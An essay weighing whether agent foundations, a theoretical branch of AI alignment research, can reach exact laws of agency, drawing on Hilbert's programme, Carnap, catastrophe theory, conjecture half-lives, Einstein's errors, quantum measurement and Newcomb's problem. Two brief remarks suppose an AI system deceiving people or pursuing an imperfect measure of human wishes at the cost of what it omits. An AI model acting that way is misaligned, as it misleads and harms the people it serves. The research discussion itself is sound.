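Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the new theory of infinite sets. David Hilbert wanted to keep using infinite sets without risking contradiction. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) describes the plan he announced in 1921. Mathematicians would write all of classical mathematics as formal systems of axioms, then prove that these systems never lead to a contradiction, using only "finitary" reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Hilbert hoped this would "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all".

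One of Hilbert's methods shows why this seemed possible and where it went wrong. The statement "some number has property A" refers to infinitely many numbers. Hilbert replaced it with a statement about a single term, which stands for a number that has the property if there is one. Any proof contains only finitely many of these terms. He hoped to replace each term with a number, changing the choices whenever one failed, until every line of the proof was arithmetic that anyone could check. If this worked for every proof, none could end in a contradiction, because correct arithmetic never gives 0 = 1.

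Someone still has to prove that the correcting always comes to an end. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, observes that the rewritten proofs no longer mention anything infinite, but that the argument for the method lets the infinite in again "through a back door". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that something of this sort was unavoidable. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. Finitary reasoning seems to be weaker than ordinary arithmetic, so it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, let alone the rest of mathematics.

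Few successful programmes have produced as much as Hilbert's. According to Zach (2006), Church and Turing's answer to Hilbert's decision problem grew out of it, and Gödel found his theorems while trying to carry out part of it. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by adding one assumption about infinite orderings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* describes how later work in this tradition became central to proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. Logicians now ask which assumptions they need to prove a given system consistent. So the precedent Altair relies on most came from a programme that failed to reach its main goal.

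### Carnap's inductive logic

Logicians had worked out formal rules for proof, and in 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to do the same for evidence. He wanted to derive, from logic alone, a formula for how strongly any piece of evidence supports any hypothesis.

Suppose there are only two ravens, and each is either black or not. If we give equal weight to all four combinations, seeing that the first raven is black leaves the chance that the second is black at one half, so we learn nothing about the second from the first. Carnap instead gave equal weight to each possible number of black ravens. None, one and two each get a probability of one third, and the two ways of having exactly one get one sixth each. If the first raven is black, the remaining possibilities are that both are black (one third) and that only the first is (one sixth), so the chance that the second is black rises to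 two thirds.

Carnap soon found that this was one of infinitely many rules, which learn from experience at different speeds, and that logic gave no reason to choose one of them. Nelson Goodman found a worse problem. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Carnap's rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so they predict that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green if the language's basic word is "green", and blue if it is "grue". The prediction therefore depends on the choice of language, a dependence that Gödel was pleased to see computability avoid.

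Statisticians still use formulas like Carnap's to estimate frequencies from small samples. The programme also had an heir in agent foundations. Ray Solomonoff had studied under Carnap in Chicago, and his 1964 theory of prediction took up the same problem with computer programs in place of sentences. AIXI takes its weights from Solomonoff. (Something of Goodman's problem remains, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.)

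### General systems theory and catastrophe theory

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy noticed that the same equations appeared in unrelated sciences. For example, an S-shaped curve describes both bacteria filling a dish and a new product spreading through a market. In the 1940s he proposed a general theory of systems that would hold whatever the systems were made of. Altair hopes for much the same from a theory of agents.

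But bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of food, and sales level off when the seller runs out of customers. Nobody can work out when either curve will flatten, or how to prevent it, just from knowing that the two have the same shape. The economist Kenneth Boulding, who helped found a society for general systems theory, warned in 1956 that theorists give up content to gain generality. Nobody ever refuted the theory, but people who needed predictions found them in narrower subjects such as control theory and ecology. What remained was mostly a vocabulary, which managers and family therapists took up. Von Bertalanffy's most durable equation, which fisheries biologists still use, describes how animals grow. He derived it from their metabolism, not from the properties of systems in general.

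Catastrophe theory had a real theorem at its centre. The French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle into the lowest nearby point of a smooth landscape, like a ball in a valley. A slow change in the landscape can make the valley vanish, and the ball then rolls suddenly into another. In the theory, which he published in 1972, Thom concluded that when no more than four quantities control the landscape, these jumps typically take one of seven forms.

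Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied catastrophe theory to the behaviour of dogs, with fear and rage as the controlling quantities. In his model, a frightened dog that is growing angrier cowers until its rage reaches a certain level, then attacks, and keeps attacking even after its rage has fallen below that level. Zeeman offered similar models of prison riots and stock market crashes. In 1977 and 1978 the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler criticised this work, arguing that nobody had shown that rage or social tension was the kind of quantity the theorem required, and that the models predicted little that people didn't already know. Enthusiasm for the theory collapsed, although physicists went on using it for light and for buckling beams, where they know the underlying function.

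Thom's mathematics was correct and had uses, but most of the excitement was about subjects where nobody had shown it applied. This seems the most likely way for agent foundations to go wrong while appearing to go well.

This sample of failed formalisations is biased too, so it doesn't show that failures usually leave something valuable. People remember Hilbert's programme largely because of what came out of it. The typical failure probably resembles the work that Altair described, which someone abandons before there is anything to publish. We also can't get a base rate by comparing these five failures with the five successes in the table, because the resulting 50 per cent would reflect only how many of each somebody had chosen to discuss.

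### How long do conjectures stay open?

Mathematical conjectures are easier to count, because people write down the unsolved ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020) reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the group used the Kaplan-Meier method, which statisticians developed for studies where some patients are still alive when researchers collect the data.

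An invented example with six problems shows how this method handles censored cases. Mathematicians solved three after 10, 30 and 60 years, and the other three are still open after 20, 50 and 100 years. At 10, 30 and 60 years, one takes the problems that reached that age unsolved, calculates the fraction that were not solved at that age, and multiplies it by the fractions from the earlier ages.

| Years since posed | What happens | Problems being followed | Estimated share still open |
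|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One solved | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | One leaves, still open | 5 | 83% |
| 30 | One solved | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
| 50 | One leaves, still open | 3 | 62.5% |
| 60 | One solved | 2 | 62.5% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 100 | One leaves, still open | 1 | 31% |

Each open problem is counted for the years it has been observed, then leaves the sample without being counted as solved. The estimated share of problems still unsolved falls below half at 60 years, which is the half-life. Using only the three solved problems would have given 30 years.

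AI Impacts found a half-life of 117 years for the real conjectures. The data fitted an exponential curve closely, so a conjecture has roughly the same chance of being solved in any year, however long it has been open. With this half-life, the chance is about 6 per cent per decade.

The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for open problems on the list, but not for conjectures missing from it. Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. People may also notice a conjecture more because it is hard, which would make the estimate too long. She adds that very recent solutions may be easier to remember, and that part of the curve is based on few cases. She does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

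In December 2010, *New Scientist* estimated about a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, using only the solution times of 18 solved problems. (P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) A reader objected that the method ignored unsolved problems. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 84 were still open. They estimated that mathematicians solve about 1 per cent of the open ones each year. This gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years, since a few very long waits pull up the average. AI Impacts also used Wikipedia and got a half-life 70 per cent longer.

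Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP, which is still open, a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1 per cent a year also gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. When they wrote, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11 per cent.

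They acknowledged that their data were weak. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year, so there were few old ones to study, and several quite different curves fitted about equally well. They also suspected that the list was missing many conjectures solved within a few years or decades, because a problem usually becomes famous only after it has gone unsolved for some time. Both studies came before AI systems began settling open conjectures in large numbers.

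### A missing definition is a different kind of problem

Bergal wrote that these figures may be informative about theoretical problems in AI to the extent that such problems resemble mathematical ones. Unlike conjectures, many problems in agent foundations were not well-posed when they were first raised. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. That problem was well-posed from the day he wrote it down, so a study would count from that day.

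The question of what an agent is has no such date. Altair writes that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. An exact statement is a large part of what they are trying to produce, and the count for a conjecture begins only once it has been stated exactly. The 117 years therefore leave out the stage that much of agent foundations is in. For probability, that stage lasted from Pascal and Fermat's letters until at least 1900.

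The two kinds of problem also end differently. When someone finds a counterexample to a conjecture, mathematicians count the conjecture as resolved and take it off the list. A bad definition may go out of fashion, as general systems theory did, with no date on which it failed. Gödel could refute Hilbert's programme within ten years because Hilbert had said quite precisely what he wanted to prove.

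A definition can still take less than 117 years. Turing found his within about a year of hearing Newman's lecture, and answered Hilbert's question in the same paper. Some questions in agent foundations are already well posed, and 117 years may be much too high an estimate for these. For example, after Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities for logical statements, two researchers soon settled whether a computer could approximate them. Mathematicians answer small questions like this all the time, and hardly any stay open long enough to be included in an encyclopedia.

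## Could agency have simple laws, as physics does?

A mathematical theory can be exact without describing anything in the world, but the laws of physics have to match what happens. A few of those laws cover everything from cannonballs to moons. Some researchers expect agency to have laws like these, which would hold for people, companies and AI systems.

In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this expectation "realism about rationality", and said that his doubts about agent foundations were closely tied to his doubts about it. He asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. (People in AI safety still can't agree on what exactly the disagreement is, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki.)

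An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and a collision leaves the total unchanged. If a one-tonne car moving at 20 metres per second hits a parked one-tonne car and they lock together, they will move off at 10 metres per second, whatever their make. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. Biologists need this concept, but nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from a few basic traits. Thick fur, for example, helps in a cold climate but harms in a hot one. Ngo argued that no short formula for fitness exists, because it would have to describe the whole organism and its environment. He thought human minds and neural networks were just as messy.

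Vanessa Kosoy replied that fitness has a perfectly good definition and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematics. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, gave the Price equation as an example. Suppose half the rabbits in a field run at 10 metres per second and have three young each, while the other half run at 8 and have one each. If the young run as fast as their parents, the average speed rises from 9 to 9.5. The Price equation gives this change for any trait in any population, from the covariance between the trait and the number of young. It is as exact as the law of momentum, but applying it still requires counting the young.

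So agency might have exact laws with messy inputs. Filan expected a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, which also needs measurements of each material before engineers can use it.

### Would a messier theory be any use?

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists can't calculate a rabbit's fitness, but the theory of evolution still helps them a great deal.

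Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, disagreed. He argued that people can build on a theory only if its predictions are extremely precise. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits, because the addition practically always works. A theory of agents would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe AI. Shah didn't expect an imprecise theory to remain useful over so many steps. Demski answered that computer security experts don't need an exact model of every attacker and instead look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. That is a good standard, but nobody has yet used agent foundations to make such an argument about a real AI system.

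Kosoy thought the general theory was needed because any powerful system that pursues an imperfect measure of what people want may sacrifice what the measure leaves out, whatever hardware it runs on. An aircraft designer, by contrast, can ignore most of fundamental physics.

Ngo later restated his objection. Much of agent foundations studies agents with unlimited intelligence, as Einstein studied motion at the speed of light. Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining an animal that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring, and he thought "perfect fitness" might not make sense. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction is about reasoners with limited time. He described the field as starting with an ideal and trying to make it more realistic.

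The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends a similar method in cognitive science. Researchers first calculate what a perfectly rational person would do and compare that with what people actually do. For example, if people forget the beginning of a long list, the researchers add a limit on memory, calculate the best anyone could do within that limit, and compare again. Fleig-Goldstein shows that models that assume more rationality are easier to refute, which is a reason to try them first. But the method depends on checking each model against behaviour, and most research in agent foundations has not included that step.

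### Planets and start-ups

A reader, Villiam, answered Ngo with a story about two groups of early astronomers. The first group says that planets must follow a simple rule, so they must move in circles, the simplest shape. The second says that nature is too complicated for any such rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will eventually work out the orbits because, unlike the second group, they have a reason to keep looking.

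Ngo agreed about the planets but thought the example misleading, because planetary motion is fairly easy to describe mathematically and astronomers could only watch it. People who want to know what makes a start-up succeed can try things and see what works. He thought people who experiment this way make progress, while those who look for a mathematical theory of start-ups may spend years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. He said that using an example from physics was itself a case of realism about rationality.

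Another reader objected that planets seem easy only because somebody has solved the problem. That is true, but the first group also needed good data. Johannes Kepler found a theory based on circles that fitted Mars to within eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He gave it up because Tycho Brahe's observations were accurate to about two minutes. Earlier observations were often wrong by ten minutes or more, so they would have given him no reason to try an ellipse. Researchers who expect simple laws of agency could be right, as the first group was, and still fail to find them because their data are too imprecise.

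In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had criticised. He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote that he believes the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics and politics can help with alignment. If he is right, researchers can test their theories on firms and governments as well as on AI. One critic of such theories replied that natural selection can explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since the colony survives or dies together, but not how millions of people build a country. Ngo's comment cited no new result about agents. His change of mind is mildly encouraging because he was an informed critic, but it doesn't settle the question he asked in 2018.

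### How much did Einstein already know?

People who think theory can run ahead of experiment often mention Albert Einstein. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that gravity bends light about as much as his general theory of relativity predicted. Einstein reportedly said that if the result had gone against him, he would have been sorry for the good Lord, because the theory is correct. In the usual version he is answering a journalist, but according to *Einsteinian blunders*, the story comes from his student Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, who asked him about this after he had heard the good news. In December 1919 he wrote to Arthur Eddington, who had led the eclipse expeditions, that physicists would have to abandon the whole theory if gravity turned out not to redden light.

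Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that such confidence could be reasonable. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, or 27 yes-or-no answers that each halve the number of candidates. Yudkowsky argued that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence before he could think of the right equations, and that it would be odd if he had just enough to think of them but too little to believe them. The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been one of the lucky ones.

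Einstein did have a lot to work with. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky stresses that the mass that makes an object hard to push exactly equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why heavy and light things fall at the same rate. The physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in twenty million by 1889. The equality suggested to Einstein that gravity is a kind of inertia. His theory also had to agree with special relativity, conserve energy and momentum, and reproduce Newton's results for almost every planet.

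All this evidence did not prevent a mistake. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an earlier version of general relativity, known as the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. In 1914 Einstein wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted "the correctness of the whole system", whether or not that year's eclipse observation succeeded. The American Institute of Physics's *Einstein's portrait* quotes this letter. He wrote in another letter, dated March 1914 and included in the Einstein Papers, that he no longer had "the slightest doubt".

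But the *Entwurf* theory was wrong. According to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012), it predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the value in Einstein's final theory. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. Good photographs would have shown about twice the predicted bending.

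The theory also disagreed with a decades-old measurement. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around its orbit, and astronomers could explain all of this motion except 43 seconds of arc per century. The *Entwurf* theory gave about half the missing amount, as *The Impact of World War I on Relativity* (2017) reports. Einstein and Besso had calculated this in 1913, yet Einstein was still confident the next year. He began to doubt the theory in 1915 because of a contradiction he could find with pencil and paper, which was that the theory failed for a rotating observer. He later listed both problems among three reasons for losing faith in it, according to *Nova Geminorum 1912 and the Origin of the Idea of Gravitational Lensing* (2007). His final equations, in November 1915, gave the full 43 seconds with nothing adjusted to fit.

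The letters support Hanson, since Einstein was just as sure of the wrong theory as he later was of the right one. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence had already narrowed the choice a great deal, because the *Entwurf* theory shared much of its mathematics with the final one. Elegance could not have settled the remaining choice, because the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory that was simpler and more natural than the *Entwurf* theory, but in which gravity did not bend light.

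Einstein also wanted new measurements. He had asked astronomers for help for years and even hoped they could detect the bending of light near Jupiter, according to *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026). Altair is right that people already have plenty of experience with agents, but none of it is as exact as Eötvös's result. Agent foundations also has no established number, like the 43 seconds, that a wrong theory would fail to match.

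### The early universe and the atomic bomb

Altair also cites as precedents the cosmologists who worked out a precise theory of the origin of the universe without being able to experiment on it, and the nuclear physicists who got the first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try".

Cosmology is a precedent for making progress without experiments, but that progress depended on new data. Cosmologists had few observations at first, so their theories were uncertain. In 1917 Einstein assumed that the universe was not expanding and added a term to his equations to keep it still. By 1929 Edwin Hubble had estimated the distances of two dozen galaxies and found that the farther ones were generally moving away faster. Some leading cosmologists still preferred a universe with no beginning until 1965, when two radio astronomers reported a faint microwave glow from every direction,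 which the Big Bang theory had predicted. In 1998 measurements of exploding stars showed that the expansion was speeding up, though most cosmologists had expected it to be slowing down. Today's precise figures, such as the universe's age of 13.8 billion years, depend on satellite maps of the microwave glow, which have millions of pixels.

The nuclear physicists did have experiments. In the autumn of 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built more than a dozen piles of graphite and uranium, all too small to sustain a chain reaction, and measured how the neutrons multiplied. They then built the full-sized pile layer by layer, counting neutrons as they went, and it worked as Fermi had calculated. At Los Alamos, physicists planned one bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they tested plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would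 have fizzled, so they dropped the design. Before the first test explosion, in July 1945, the physicists bet on its yield. Their guesses ran from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons.

Bomb designers could be badly wrong when they lacked a measurement. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one type of lithium in it would do nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

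A better precedent for Altair is the calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Nobody could test this safely. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, even if the reaction were far more likely than they had reason to think. This was the sort of argument Demski wanted, with few assumptions and a wide margin. But the physicists could make it because they already had a well-tested theory of how hot gas loses energy.

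### Do physicists have an advantage?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who looks for concepts that any intelligent system would come to use, thinks physicists are unusually good at the hardest alignment problems. He wrote that once physicists understand these problems, they tend to see ways to start on them immediately, while others see none.

The anonymous commenter from Altair's discussion asked whether physicists owe their success to their own ability or to their subject. Grand physical theories are hard to invent but comparatively easy to check, because physicists can rule out bad ones with experiments and telescopes. Physicists still argue about what quantum mechanics means, but they agree on what it predicts. Another reader found this explanation of their success plausible, but thought something else was holding back progress on alignment.

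Wentworth's evidence is his own experience of who makes progress. Physicists may well be better at finding a place to start, since they have practice deciding which details to ignore. But without experiments, they could take much longer to find out that they had chosen a bad one.

### The comparison with string theory

String theory is the usual example of physics without such checks. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and it might unite gravity with the other forces. But testing it directly could take about a million billion times the energy of the largest particle collider, and the theory allows an enormous number of universes. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Altair's essay, explained that many of these contain the particles we know, usually with others that nobody has seen. To match our universe, one of them must also give the right masses and forces, which are hard to calculate.

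Nate Showell, another commenter, thought agent foundations had the same fault. String theorists study extreme energies and agent foundations researchers study extreme intelligence, so neither group can test its theories on what it studies. Showell suspected that both groups use the real world mainly as something to fit their models to afterwards.

Altair called this a misconception. He said he wants to understand agency in general and produce a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replied that, whatever the field's goal, its method was to study extreme intelligence, and he asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that most of the work uses this method.

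Altair's position is harder to defend because he writes in his essay that experiments on existing AI models would be useless to him, since the models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. If so, it is hard to see how such experiments could test his theory once he has it. He might reply that a finished theory would cover weak agents as well as strong ones, but then studying weak agents could also help him find it. Still, agent foundations has one advantage over string theory, which is that people, animals and AI models are all easy to observe. It lacks a theory that makes predictions about them definite enough to test.

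### Laws for complex systems

Mateusz Bagiński's comparison with complex systems allows for laws that leave out most of the detail. His example is Kleiber's law. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber reported that an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy.

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived this from the network of blood vessels:

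- The smallest vessels, the capillaries, are about the same size in every mammal, and each supplies a fixed amount of energy. If there are *N* of them, energy use is proportional to *N*.
- Vessels keep the same total cross-section when they branch, so the total cross-section at every level is also proportional to *N*.
- To reach every part of a three-dimensional body, the longest vessels must have a length proportional to the cube root of *N*.
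- The volume of blood is therefore proportional to *N* times its cube root, which is *N* to the power of 4/3.
- Blood makes up about the same share of every mammal's mass, so mass is proportional to *N*^(4/3), and energy use to mass^(3/4).

This is a simple law about something very messy, and it doesn't depend on the choice of animal. But it came from measurements, and the explanation came 65 years later. Biologists still argue about whether the exponent is closer to two thirds for some groups, and whether the model's assumptions are realistic. The law also can't predict what a particular mouse will do next.

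A theory of agency might be like this too. It could let us calculate, for example, how far ahead an agent with a given amount of computing power can usefully plan, but not what the agent is planning. Such a law would be a real discovery, but to find out whether a particular AI system will deceive them, people would still have to examine that system. Bagiński didn't claim to know whether agency belongs with complex systems or with computation, and thought researchers would have to find out.

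### Do language models resemble an ideal predictor?

When Showell asked for predictions, Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on AIXI's failures, offered one of his own under Altair's essay. Language models can pick up a pattern from the text in front of them without further training, so Wyeth had predicted that they would do reasonably well on data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, in which longer programs count for less. He reported that they apparently do. He also mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, which he had not yet looked into, that training a model on similar artificial data first makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth took the two together as some evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but called the connection "very loose".

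He deserves credit for making a prediction that could have failed. But short programs dominate Solomonoff's distribution, and many of them produce simple patterns, such as the same few digits repeated. Any good general predictor should predict those well, so doing so doesn't show that Solomonoff's theory explains how language models work. A better test would use data for which his theory and a rival explanation make different predictions. Even a perfect match would leave Emmy's problems unsolved, since the theory doesn't cover them.

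## What do quantum mechanics and Newcomb's problem suggest?

Altair expects that when someone publishes the right framework for agency, everyone who reads it will agree with it. That happened with computability, but people can also state a question exactly and still disagree about the answer. Physicists have had the equations of quantum mechanics since the 1920s and still argue about what they describe. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, a choice between taking one box or both that can be explained in a paragraph.

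Both puzzles resemble Emmy's difficulties. Quantum mechanics raises the question of what an observer made of atoms should expect to see, and Newcomb's problem concerns an agent whose world contains a model of the agent. They can't supply a base rate, since they are on the list only because nobody has settled them. But they show that a question can remain unsettled after people have stated it exactly.

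### What happens in a measurement?

Physicists describe a particle by its wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each result a measurement might give. Suppose a detector will find an electron's spin to be either up or down, and the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. Squaring these amplitudes, as the Born rule requires, gives a 36 per cent chance of up and a 64 per cent chance of down. Before the measurement, the electron is in a superposition of the two. This differs from being in one of the two states without anyone knowing which, because the parts of a superposition can interfere with each other as waves do.

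The wavefunction changes smoothly between measurements, according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. A detector is made of atoms, so the same equation should apply to it. But then the detector should end up in a superposition of showing "up" and showing "down", and so should the person reading it. Nobody has seen this, and explaining why is the measurement problem.

The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, treats measurement as special. On this view, the spin has no definite value until someone measures it. The wavefunction then "collapses" to a single result, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Critics ask what makes an interaction a measurement, given that detectors obey the same laws of physics as everything else.

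In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the wavefunction never collapses. On this view, now called many-worlds, the detector and the observer enter a superposition. The wavefunction divides into branches, and the observer sees "up" in one and "down" in another. The difficulty is explaining what a 36 per cent chance of "up" means if both results happen.

In pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. A detector shows one result because its particles are in one place. But a measurement can instantly affect a particle far away, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

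These accounts broadly predict the same experimental results, so physicists have had trouble choosing between them. In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask which they preferred, and about 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36 per cent chose Copenhagen, 17 per cent chose accounts in which the wavefunction describes only what people know, 15 per cent chose many-worlds and 7 per cent chose pilot-wave theory. Only 24 per cent thought their favourite was correct. The rest considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

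Even Copenhagen's supporters disagreed about the wavefunction, with 29 per cent saying it was real and 63 per cent saying it was only information about what a measurement would find. Researchers who had worked on philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics were the least likely to choose Copenhagen, at 20 per cent. The exact percentages may be off, because more than nine in ten of the people *Nature* contacted did not answer, but a field that had reached agreement would probably not be this divided.

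Younger physicists aren't settling on one view either. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the answers down by career stage and found varied opinions in every generation. Philosophers are just as divided. In a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 22 per cent of those who answered favoured theories like Bohm's, 19 per cent many-worlds, 17 per cent collapse and 13 per cent the view that the wavefunction describes knowledge. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about half of the philosophers who saw the question skipped it or said they didn't know enough.

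### One box or two?

The physicist William Newcomb devised his problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor whose forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time sets out two boxes. Box A contains either $1 million or nothing, and box B contains $1,000. You may take A alone or both. The predictor has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in A only if it expected you to take A alone.

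| | It expected A alone | It expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take A alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If you take A alone, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it, so you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Even if the predictor is only 50.1 per cent accurate, taking A alone still gets you $1,000 more on average.

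The case for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so the million is either in A or not, and nothing you do now can change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only A. A friend who could see inside A would advise you to take both, whatever she saw there.

One-boxers point out that they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers don't. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that someone who finds box A empty would have gained nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. One-boxers answer that a standard of rationality is no use if people who follow it reliably end up poorer. Both sides accept the payoff table and the arithmetic, but they have no agreed test for the right answer, so the problem is not well-posed even though its set-up is exact.

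In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who gave an opinion took both boxes and 31 per cent took one. The rest gave some other answer, such as being undecided. To compare these results with those from 2009, when PhilPapers asked the same question, the organisers looked only at similar departments and counted people who skipped the question as "other", which lowers both figures. On that basis, one-boxers fell from 21.3 to 20.1 per cent and two-boxers from 31.4 to 31.2. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, two-boxers fell from 35.0 to 33.5 per cent. Some people may have switched in each direction, but philosophers were no closer to agreement after eleven more years of argument.

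Most decision theorists favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent took both boxes and 21 per cent took one. Its author called them "astonishingly wrong". We can't tell from these figures whether studying decision theory changes people's minds or whether two-boxers are more likely to take it up. Yudkowsky and Soares, like many people in agent foundations, take one box. If they found a theory of agency that satisfied them, most decision theorists would think it gave the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem.

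### Progress without agreement

Physicists have nevertheless learned a great deal about the measurement problem. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. A simple version of his argument uses pairs of entangled particles, whose quantum states remain linked when they are far apart:

- Two physicists in different places each receive one particle of a pair and ask it one of three yes-or-no questions. (In practice they measure its spin in one of three directions.)
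- Whenever they happen to ask the same question, they get the same answer. The obvious explanation is that both particles left the source carrying the same list of three answers.
- Any list of three yes-or-no answers has at least two alike. So if the physicists choose different questions at random, their answers should match at least a third of the time.
- For suitable directions, quantum mechanics predicts that they match only a quarter of the time, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

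So the particles can't be carrying such lists unless an influence passes between them. Bell's theorem refuted the sort of theory Einstein hoped for, but the three main accounts survived. Bohm's followers accept the influence, Everett's deny that a measurement has just one result, and Copenhagen's supporters deny that the unasked questions had answers. Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for experiments with entangled particles. At a 2025 meeting for the centenary of quantum mechanics, Zeilinger said "There is no quantum world", meaning that quantum states describe information. Aspect replied that he disagreed.

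From the 1970s, physicists also worked out why nobody sees large objects in superpositions. Light and air molecules that bounce off a detector carry away a record of what it shows. After that, the parts of the superposition no longer interfere in any way people could detect. This process, called decoherence, takes a tiny fraction of a second for anything as big as a detector. Physicists in every camp accept it, but it doesn't explain why an observer sees one particular result.

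Decision theorists have made similar progress by turning rival intuitions into rules. In causal decision theory, you judge an action by what it causes, so you take both boxes. In evidential decision theory, you judge it by what you would expect if you learned that you had done it, so you take one. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, you ask which output of your decision procedure would turn out best, given that the predictor has modelled the same procedure, and you again take one box.

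New problems then showed where the rules differ. In one, a homeowner fears termites that would cost a million dollars. A trustworthy predictor writes to ask for $1,000, explaining that it sends the letter only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or if the house has termites and the owner won't. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on the termites, so someone known to refuse would have the same chance of termites and keep the $1,000.

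Vanessa Kosoy described another problem on the podcast AXRP. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Being someone who pays is worth, on average, ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950. Yet once the coin has landed heads, both causal and evidential reasoners refuse, because paying no longer gains them anything.

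| | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Functional (updateless version) | One box | Refuse | Pay |

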